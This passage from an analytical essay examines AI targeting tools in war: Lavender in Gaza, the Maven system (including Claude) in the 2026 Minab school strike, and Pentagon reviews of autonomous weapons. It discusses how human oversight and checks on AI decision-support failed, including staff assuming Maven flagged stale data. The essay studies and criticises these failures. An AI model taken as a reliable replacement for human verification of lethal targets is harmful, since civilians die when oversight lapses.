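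Gaza is weak evidence for deskilling, and Kelman's concept of authorisation explains the case better. Güneysu thinks soldiers' ridicule of the dead and the lack of restraint are early signs of deskilling, but he also blames Israel's rules of engagement and long-standing attitudes to Palestinians, and accepts that further research must establish how much AI contributed. Lavender had also been in broad use for only weeks when the worst of this happened, and B. was drafted just after 7 October. People can start following a new authority within weeks, but they are unlikely to forget how to make moral judgements that quickly. Some of the officers clearly had not forgotten. B. said that a strike expected to kill more than 100 civilians crossed "some red line", and he later chose to speak to a journalist.

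### A machine without fear or anger

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that human judgement is often at fault in war. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's summary of Ronald Arkin's argument that engineers could program weapons never to break the laws of war. The weapons would feel no fear or anger, would not seek revenge, and could stop the moment killing became unlawful. Peretko's *The Act of Killing* cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli for another advantage, that a machine would not withhold information about its own conduct. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* extends the point about emotions to decision-support systems.

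Amy Neustein defends Lavender along similar lines in an opinion piece on an Israeli news site. According to Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she argues that human reviewers also make errors and have biases. She adds that the hostages and pressure from Israel's allies left little time, and that relying only on human checks might have pushed the army towards less precise methods.

B. trusted statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had just lost a friend, and pointed out that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." The first quoted sentence supports Arkin, and the second supports Renic and Schwarz. Arkin's argument requires a calm machine to make killing more selective, while B. seems to have meant that the machine made killing easier to carry out.

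The people who configured Lavender were angry. All the officers said that the massacres of 7 October had greatly influenced the rules on when to fire and how many civilians could die, and one thought the policy had "an element of revenge". Software without emotions can still carry out a vengeful policy if people set a low threshold and a high allowance for civilian deaths. Arkin's proposal would address this problem only if engineers built in legal limits that angry commanders could not change.

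Evidence for the reply would have to compare people and machines at the same task. Researchers could take several hundred past cases in which reliable evidence later established who was a fighter, then give experienced analysts and the software only the information available at the time. They would count both the civilians wrongly identified as fighters and the fighters missed, and repeat the test with analysts who were rushed or had recently lost friends. A fair field test would apply the same rules on civilian deaths to both methods and compare how many civilians died for each militant killed. The army's reported sample measured only the machine, and nobody has published an error rate for the older manual procedure, so the 90 per cent figure is not enough to judge whether Lavender was better or worse than the officers it replaced.

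### Knowledge, time or the will to ask

The commanders who approved Lavender knew that it was wrong one time in ten. They may not have understood the system, or they may have lacked the time or the will to check it. Altiorem's *The use of the Lavender in Gaza and the law of targeting*, a summary of a legal study by Emelie Andersin, recommends slower decisions and thorough human review as well as better technical literacy among commanders.

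Abraham does not name the commanders who approved Lavender's broad use, so it is unknown how much they understood. Technical knowledge would have helped them see that lowering the threshold made the 90 per cent accuracy figure out of date, and that loose training data could spread errors, but they did not need statistics to ask who the other 10 per cent were. The institution also had expertise, since the head of Unit 8200 had written a book about such machines.

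Time was short, but the army had some choice about how to use it. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. A hundred officers taking ten minutes over each name would finish in about eight working days. A ten-minute check could reveal that a man was a policeman, even if it might not settle whether he was a fighter. If "dozens" meant 50 a day, B.'s own checks took him about 17 minutes a day in total. One officer defended the haste partly by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time, which is a judgement about priorities.

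The pressure for numbers may have come from the top. According to TRT Haber's summary of the newer +972 investigation, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the military had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it had not hit 5,000 and, when told that these were the approved targets, said he did not care about targets. This is a partisan outlet's account of a private meeting, but it resembles the goal-setting in the die-roll experiments. A lower-ranking officer said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

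On the officers' account, the will to ask was the scarcest of the three. They say the army knew its error rate and accepted it, reduced human review to a check of the target's sex, and stopped finding out who had died in strikes on junior militants. None of them mentions a second sample after the threshold changed. B. and his colleagues already knew that the people wrongly marked included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people with second-hand phones, and a commander could have asked them.

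## The Minab school strike of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. The mistake began with an old record that people had written and other people had failed to correct, unlike Lavender's mistakes, which began with a machine's prediction about a person.

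The Pentagon had released nothing from its inquiry by mid-October, so the internal details come mostly from unnamed officials. Many of them spoke to Bloomberg, whose reports ran in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) and, three months later, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

### The strike and the death toll

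The air strikes began on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026), they started at 9:45 a.m., and by 10 the staff were reportedly asking parents to collect their children. A Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hit the school just under an hour later, before many families had arrived. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that 170 to 264 pupils were present and counts three missiles, while Bloomberg mentions two.

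President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* points out that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. By 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) had cited a preliminary American finding that the United States carried out the attack.

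Nearly every death toll comes from Iranian officials or state media, and the figures differ. The early figures appear in Stewart and Ali's Reuters report *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* and The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Later figures appear in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) and Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*.

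| Who gave the figure | When | Number killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Early March | 150 pupils |
| Iranian state media, quoted by The Washington Post | March | At least 175 |
| The prosecutor in Minab | April | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg | June | Nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children |
| Iranian state media, quoted by CNN | July | 168 children and 14 adults |
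| Bloomberg | September | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | More than 150, including about 120 children |
| Lawyers for the families | At a court hearing in Tehran | 168 |

The prosecutor gave the most detailed count: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. State media reported that 168 children died, but they may have mistaken the total death toll for the number of children, since the families' lawyers use the same figure for everyone who died.

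In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand said that only the regime had confirmed any numbers and that the graves did not match them. She also asked why 65 boys, a figure she had heard from local people, would be in a girls' school. Boys evidently did attend, because an injured second-grade boy later testified in Tehran. Her complaint about the lack of independent confirmation is fair, although the figure of about 120 children has changed little since April.

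### How the school stayed on the target list

The school is less than 100 yards from the naval base. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall between them was built some time between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A lawyer for the families told the Tehran court that the school had opened in September 2015. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, but others came from Minab's mostly Baluch population, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

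In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, the official database the armed forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached a commander. Others reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected its entry.

The *New York Times*, cited by the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that targeting staff were using seven-year-old pictures. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the walls, separate entrances and playground had already been there for at least a year. Old imagery therefore probably doesn't explain the whole error, and somebody must also have misread the pictures or not looked at them closely.

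MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. In 2020 the audit office GAO said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. A Pentagon targeting manual revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for target lists and no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack. A building wrongly filed as a naval facility was therefore presumably missing from the no-strike list.

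The Pentagon knew from experience that its records on countries it had not recently fought could be badly out of date. In the mid-2010s, some of its data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts to update it. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, officials ordered new images of several thousand old targets there, and updating the critical ones took more than a year.

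### What Maven did with the record

Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned the attack using Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. In Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, describes Maven as combining radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can select a target on the screen, and the software suggests which unit should attack it and with what weapon. Since late 2024 Maven had also included Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which helped staff generate and rank targets. Maven counts as a decision-support system because people still approve the strikes.

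The school was entered into Maven under its old label, along with other potential targets. Centcom wanted to hit the Guard's navy early, and the site was recommended as a target for the first day. In past wars, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, but much of the work now took minutes.

Several people should then have checked the recommendation. American procedure normally involves imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that reviewers recheck planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but a reviewer who sees only outdated information has little reason to ask.

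Commanders can also order an optional process called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this before the first day of a war would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the attack, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it remains unclear whether Centcom used this particular process.

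### A thousand targets in a day

In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry said the administration's demand left less time to finalise targets.

Cohen reports that critical databases contained warnings that the intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets.

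Analysts might still have been able to do a basic check of every target. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets is 500 hours of work, which 25 analysts could finish in two ten-hour days. They could not have gathered new intelligence on every site in that time, as the North Korean effort shows, but at Minab the evidence already existed in commercial satellite images and on the school's own website.

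### The civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon had employed people whose job included looking for civilians near planned targets. The Biden administration expanded this work after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. It hired about 166 people to do this, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Crootof also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

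Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, dismantled most of these teams and also cut the Pentagon's weapons testers. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had reduced the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team from ten to one. These figures fit Crootof's, since cutting 166 posts by 90 per cent would leave about 17.

No member of the civilian-protection staff reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a separate decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. Reviewers would have mapped the civilian surroundings, estimated how many civilians were present and looked for ways to attack that were less dangerous to them. Mapping the surroundings seems a good way to identify a school, but the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts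 about the Minab site.

### Who or what to blame

Albergotti, who writes for the news site Semafor, blames human error in intelligence work. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because an internet search could have found the school. Later reporting supports his claim of human error, since people did create the false record and leave it in place. His defence of AI is weaker, because although some AI system might have found the school, Maven had the false record and evidently did not prevent the strike.

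Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks that whether AI was involved is the wrong question. She argues that the Pentagon had a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and had abandoned the practices that could have fixed it. She warns that AI makes bad data more dangerous by letting people act on it faster and on a larger scale, and that adding a human to approve the result does not solve the problem. The false record survived the years when the civilian-protection programme was at full strength, which is a difficulty for her argument, though the programme's staff may never have had a reason to look at Minab before 2026 because no strike there was imminent.

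The officials involved in the inquiry also named overreliance on AI as a cause. They said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. This goes a little beyond ordinary automation bias, because the staff seem to have relied on a check that Maven was not performing.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract. Palantir's reply and the officials' account could both be true, because software can work as specified while its users rely on it for something else.

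All these accounts depend on people with interests to protect. An official close to the inquiry may prefer to blame a contractor or a political appointee rather than fellow officers, and Palantir has a product to sell. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, suggests questions that the inquiry should answer, and the following table lists those that would help most to decide between the explanations.

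| What the Pentagon's records could show | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the warnings about old intelligence covered the school's own entry, and who bypassed them | A commander who saw such a warning would bear more blame than the analysts or the software |
| Whether anybody vetted the school, and with which images | Missing a visible playground would be an analyst's failure, while ordering no vetting would be the command's |
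| What Palantir's contract, manuals and trainers said Maven would check | A promise to flag old data would undermine the company's reply |
| Whether staff left out a check because they thought Maven had done it | Without this, overreliance on AI may have been common at Centcom but made no difference here |
| Whether planners had chosen the school before Maven recommended it | If they had, the software mainly speeded up an existing mistake |
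| How often civilian-protection staff had caught mislabelled buildings before the cuts | A good record would strengthen Crootof's argument |

On the public evidence, Crootof's explanation accounts for the most failures. The unlinked tool, the neglected database, the missing reviewers and the rush all resulted from how the institution worked, and several of these problems were years old. Her explanation also accounts for the analysts' errors, which a sound process would have caught. Overreliance on AI is a plausible but less complete explanation, as nobody has publicly described a check at Minab that a person skipped because of Maven.

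### What the leaders could see

Leaders received and announced a great deal of information about the volume and speed of strikes. On 8 April the White House reported that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. It claimed that all the targets were legitimate. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The next day Stanley told a Palantir conference that going from identifying a target to attacking it in a single system was "revolutionary".

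None of these figures would have revealed the mistake at Minab. The missiles hit a building on the American target list, so the strike would count as a success in a simple hit rate. Even if an official had later marked it as an error, one wrong target in the first 1,000 would still have meant a success rate of 99.9 per cent.

A figure for data quality would have been more useful, and any minister could have understood it. An example is the share of targets for which staff had examined an image less than a year old. There is no public evidence that Hegseth or Trump asked for such a figure, or that the database warnings reached them. But the senior commanders below them went ahead with the strike even though, if Cohen's sources are right, they could see that the data was old.

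Officials had also seen what could happen to people who gave unwelcome assessments. Analysts normally assess strike damage in three stages. For the Minab strike, the first two, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles hit their target, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the available intelligence. About a year earlier, its review of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the country's capabilities. The White House was furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

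By early July nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". An American official gave a more innocent reason, that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the usual review. Either way, officers still planning strikes on Iran could learn little from the case. Centcom let only a handful of people see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed.

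Officials described the strike to Bloomberg as the result of many small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. The analyst who left the remark, the reviewers who did not update the record and the staff who trusted Maven could each have regarded the final check as somebody else's job. This illustrates organisational distance well, but we cannot infer from it how responsible any of them felt.

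### Letters from Congress and the UN finding

In March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the armed forces were using AI in Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the school strike as a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a congressional hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from fighters and what part AI plays in it.

Hegseth had announced that a general from outside Centcom would lead the inquiry. An unnamed official, quoted by the legal site Lawfare, said its task was to find out how the mistake had happened, not whether it had. The general submitted a report in April, but Centcom kept it for further review. An official explained that the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what had gone wrong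 and what the Pentagon was doing to prevent a repeat. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote again on 8 October.

That month, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officials had not settled on a release date. Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they could not force an answer to their letters.

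Legislation could be more effective. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. This wording is weak because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. In October it still described the investigation as ongoing, although officials said it had been almost finished for months. The Senate's draft also sought to compel the report's release. In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that linked the bombing to his cuts in civilian protection.

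Congress also had a warning before the war. Its own audit office, GAO, described the database's faults in 2020. Legislators did not need to understand Maven to ask whether the Pentagon had fixed those faults.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. That is a lower standard than criminal courts require. The finding covered Minab and a strike the same day in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians. Centcom denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike. According to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*, the mission thought the failure to update and verify the Minab record "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.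 It also cited public statements by leaders such as Hegseth, who had said the war would have no "stupid rules of engagement". The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information.

Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness. It considers the failure at Minab obvious enough to make innocent explanations difficult. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The database warnings would be the best additional evidence, because a commander who knew that the database entry for the school was unreliable is much easier to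 call reckless than one who trusted a false label.

The White House dismissed the finding and said Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes. Others asked why Iran had put a school beside a base, and Zand accused Iran of using children as shields. Iran's choice of location put the pupils at greater risk, but it does not explain why planners aimed at the school building itself, which had been behind its own wall for about a decade.

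### More checking by software

Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. In June the Pentagon introduced an effort to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for similar purposes. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Under the revised targeting manual, commands should now set guidance for reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for identifying a target. Cooper told Congress that Centcom was working to improve civilian protection, and in October the command held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some foreign allies.

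An automatic search would probably have found the school at Minab, and it can cover thousands of sites that no analyst has time to revisit. It would offer less protection to a clinic or shelter that appears on no public map. Staff who once assumed that Maven checked for old data would now have better reason to assume so, and might check even less carefully themselves. To judge the new feature, an overseer would need to know how many mislabelled sites it misses. Palantir could measure this by planting known errors in a test database.

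The bigger weakness is that a warning helps only if somebody has the time and authority to act on it. The databases already contained warnings in February, and commanders bypassed them to meet a deadline. Requiring a named officer to look at a recent image before any strike on a flagged target would address this more directly than another alert, but it would slow the opening attack.

American strikes have continued to kill civilians. On 1 September bombs hit a wedding in Kuhestak, about 30 miles south of Minab, and killed five people, including a four-year-old boy. The United States said it was aiming at a communications tower. Vice President JD Vance promised an investigation, but Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* found no sign of one. The case cannot show whether the new checks work, because it did not involve a mislabelled building. The Pentagon has not published how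 many strikes the checks have stopped.

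## How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons, and what its reviewers can see

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive does not cover Maven, the software that Centcom used to plan the Minab strike, because Maven leaves the decision to attack with people. It requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. These officials cannot test a weapon themselves, so they rely on lawyers, testers and AI specialists. In 2026 congressional auditors reported that the Pentagon had cut most of its independent testing posts and left most of its responsible-AI posts empty.

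### Who has to approve what

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons that do not meet one of its exemptions also need approval from three officials at each stage.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends. Plans for realistic tests exist, and lawyers have done a preliminary review. |
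| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests have shown that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators can understand its controls and switch it on and off, and lawyers have finished their review. |

When officials first review a weapon, it is unfinished, so they can judge only a design and plans. By the time test results arrive, the Pentagon has spent the money and commanders may be waiting for delivery, which makes a refusal more awkward. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

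The officials learn about the weapon mainly from other people's reports. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a working group was to help them consider all the department's interests during a review. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the directive requires new tests, so a report on the earlier version should not be enough to justify the retrained system.

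The main exemption is for weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise these weapons, and they must target objects rather than people. Some non-lethal weapons are also exempt, and the directive does not apply to cyber weapons at all.

An aircraft counts as an object even with a crew inside, so a Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption. The rationale for the exemption is that such weapons have existed for decades and ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe, but those reviews were not enough to make Patriot safe in 2003.

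Outsiders can't tell how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had since, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. The lack of known reviews could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, that programme managers had designed their weapons to avoid review, or that the reviews were secret.

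### A checklist of existing rules

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, defends it in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He describes the two senior reviews as a "simple checklist" based on existing rules. He argues that any weapon should be able to meet the checklist's requirements, because any weapon ought to work as intended and be usable within the law. A weapon that could not comply with the law of armed conflict would fail these reviews, but it would have failed the usual legal review anyway.

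Horowitz is mainly trying to correct people inside the Pentagon who think the directive bans autonomous weapons. It does not ban any, and it does not regulate research, experiments or prototypes. He thinks these misunderstandings create a fear of bureaucracy that slows the armed forces down, at a time when jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot and a war in the Pacific might leave American forces without reliable communications.

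The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and people can exercise that judgement before the weapon is launched. Horowitz also rejects the belief that it requires a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. He imagines a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot fires the missile, which then turns on its seeker and uses image-recognition software to find an aircraft, and nobody can call it back. He thinks this still involves human judgement, as firing today's radar-guided missiles does.

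This is a reasonable reading of the directive, but it depends heavily on what the commander knows before launch. Horowitz says the decision must be informed. A commander who cannot intervene after launch needs to know how often the seeker mistakes an airliner for a bomber, and in what weather. The commander can learn this only from tests.

The Pentagon's public statements add to the confusion. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the targeting manual that the armed forces revised in April 2026. A new chapter anticipates a move from systems in which people initiate actions to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor it, and suggests that fast-moving wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical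 operational decisions". Horowitz's article explains that Directive 3000.09 does not guarantee this, but a legislator who heard the official might assume that a rule does.

The checklist's simplicity has advantages. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that by adding a flowchart and the working group, the 2023 version turned a vague process into one officials could follow, without imposing major new limits. A checklist also lets someone with no technical training see whether a step is missing, though it is much less help in judging whether the step was done well.

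If Horowitz is right that the senior review adds no new requirements, its main value must be that officials outside the programme take a second look. This helps when one of their advisers knows enough to question the programme's account. If the officials and their advisers all rely on that account, the three extra signatures give the decision more authority, but the review adds little knowledge.

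The directive may soon change. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the update should account for AI's rapidly growing capabilities and that Trump wants systems that "respect the chain of command".

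### What the lawyers need from the engineers

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. In a weapons legal review, lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target.

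Lawyers can review a rifle mostly from its specification and what doctors know about wounds. The rifle doesn't choose its target, so they can leave targeting to the soldier and the rules of engagement. Software that picks out tanks takes over part of the soldier's task, so the ability to tell a tank from a tractor becomes a property of the weapon. Nobody can determine from a blueprint whether the software has that ability, and even the engineers who trained it have to test it to find out.

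Suppose the lawyers learn that the software examined 300 tractors and never mistook one for a tank. By the rule of three, which also applied to Patriot's clean record in 1991, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent. That limit holds only for conditions like those of the trial. If all 300 tractors stood in dry fields, the lawyers would need an engineer to tell them whether the software would be as accurate in mud.

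In his Radboud University master's thesis, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) examined this problem in the Dutch army through three policy documents and interviews with 11 operational, legal and technical staff. One of the three main weaknesses he found was that lethal autonomous weapons are hard to review thoroughly for legality before they are fielded. He recommends continuous testing, better data management and lasting cooperation with manufacturers, since an army cannot assess a system that its supplier keeps closed.

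Schipper also considered the "Glassbox" approach, which checks such a system without examining its inner workings. It translates a rule into behaviour that an observer can record and audit. An army could quite easily turn "stay within the permitted area" into a test. Schipper found the approach much more limited for the legal duties of telling soldiers from civilians and weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, which depend on context. Lawyers need help from the weapon's makers most with these duties.

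The thesis is a small study of one army, and the Netherlands has a treaty duty that the United States does not. Still, American lawyers face the same technical difficulty. Even a quick and careful legal review can reach the wrong conclusion if it relies on poor tests, and the person who signs it may be unable to tell.

### The independent test office

The Pentagon's best source of independent test evidence is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress set up in 1983. The armed services run most operational tests, and the office oversees them, judges the results independently and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Each of its action officers follows particular weapons and looks for flaws.

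Pete Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, cut the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

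Before the memo, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News (2026) reports that the number of posts had recovered to 45 by September 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June, breaks down where the posts went.

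| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The May figures add up to only 89, perhaps because the breakdown leaves out units that the reorganisation closed. The cyber team is nearly back to its old size, but the land warfare team, which would presumably oversee armed ground robots, has about a quarter of its old posts.

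The office's workload also fell, but by less than its staffing. It oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025, after several years of between 237 and 266. That is about 2.1 programmes per authorised post before the cuts and 3.8 with 45 posts. This is a rough measure, since some posts are administrative and a small programme needs less attention than a new bomber. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them, so the shorter list does not by itself prove neglect.

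Action officers told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes in kinds of warfare they were not expert in, or both. They specifically mentioned lacking expertise in electronic warfare. This matters a great deal for autonomous weapons because one of the main reasons to buy them is that they should keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. A tester who knows little about jamming may accept a trial in which the jamming was too weak, because they are little better able to judge it than the officials who read the report.

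The auditors found other ways in which evidence stopped reaching the testers. The office keeps its test data in a repository managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and a stoppage on the support contract disrupted access for about two months. The office also lost some of the secure rooms where staff can work on classified programmes.

The office lost influence as well as staff. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, a civilian grade roughly equal to a two-star general. The reorganisation gave their duties to lower-ranking action officers on top of their existing work. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the senior staff had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. An action officer who finds a fault may now have to argue about it with a general who wants to field the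 weapon.

Many new weapons may escape this scrutiny. The Pentagon can buy weapons through a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route. Action officers worried that the armed services could choose this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. The auditors did not say that any service had done so, but they suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly put such programmes under the office's oversight.

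### Risk, but no known failure

The action officers said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Defense News points out that the audit identified only a risk, and did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a problem the office would have caught before the cuts.

The warning may be overstated. The people who gave it had lost colleagues and status, so they had an interest in describing the damage as serious. Some of the old oversight may also have been redundant, as Hegseth claimed. Showing otherwise would require comparing how many serious faults the office found per programme before and after the cuts, and GAO does not report that comparison.

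However, the lack of a known failure is weak evidence of safety. The auditors finished only 13 months after the memo, and many weapons take longer than that to go from testing to combat. Auditors reading documents would also struggle to find a shortfall that nobody had recorded. It would probably come to light only if the weapon failed in use and somebody investigated.

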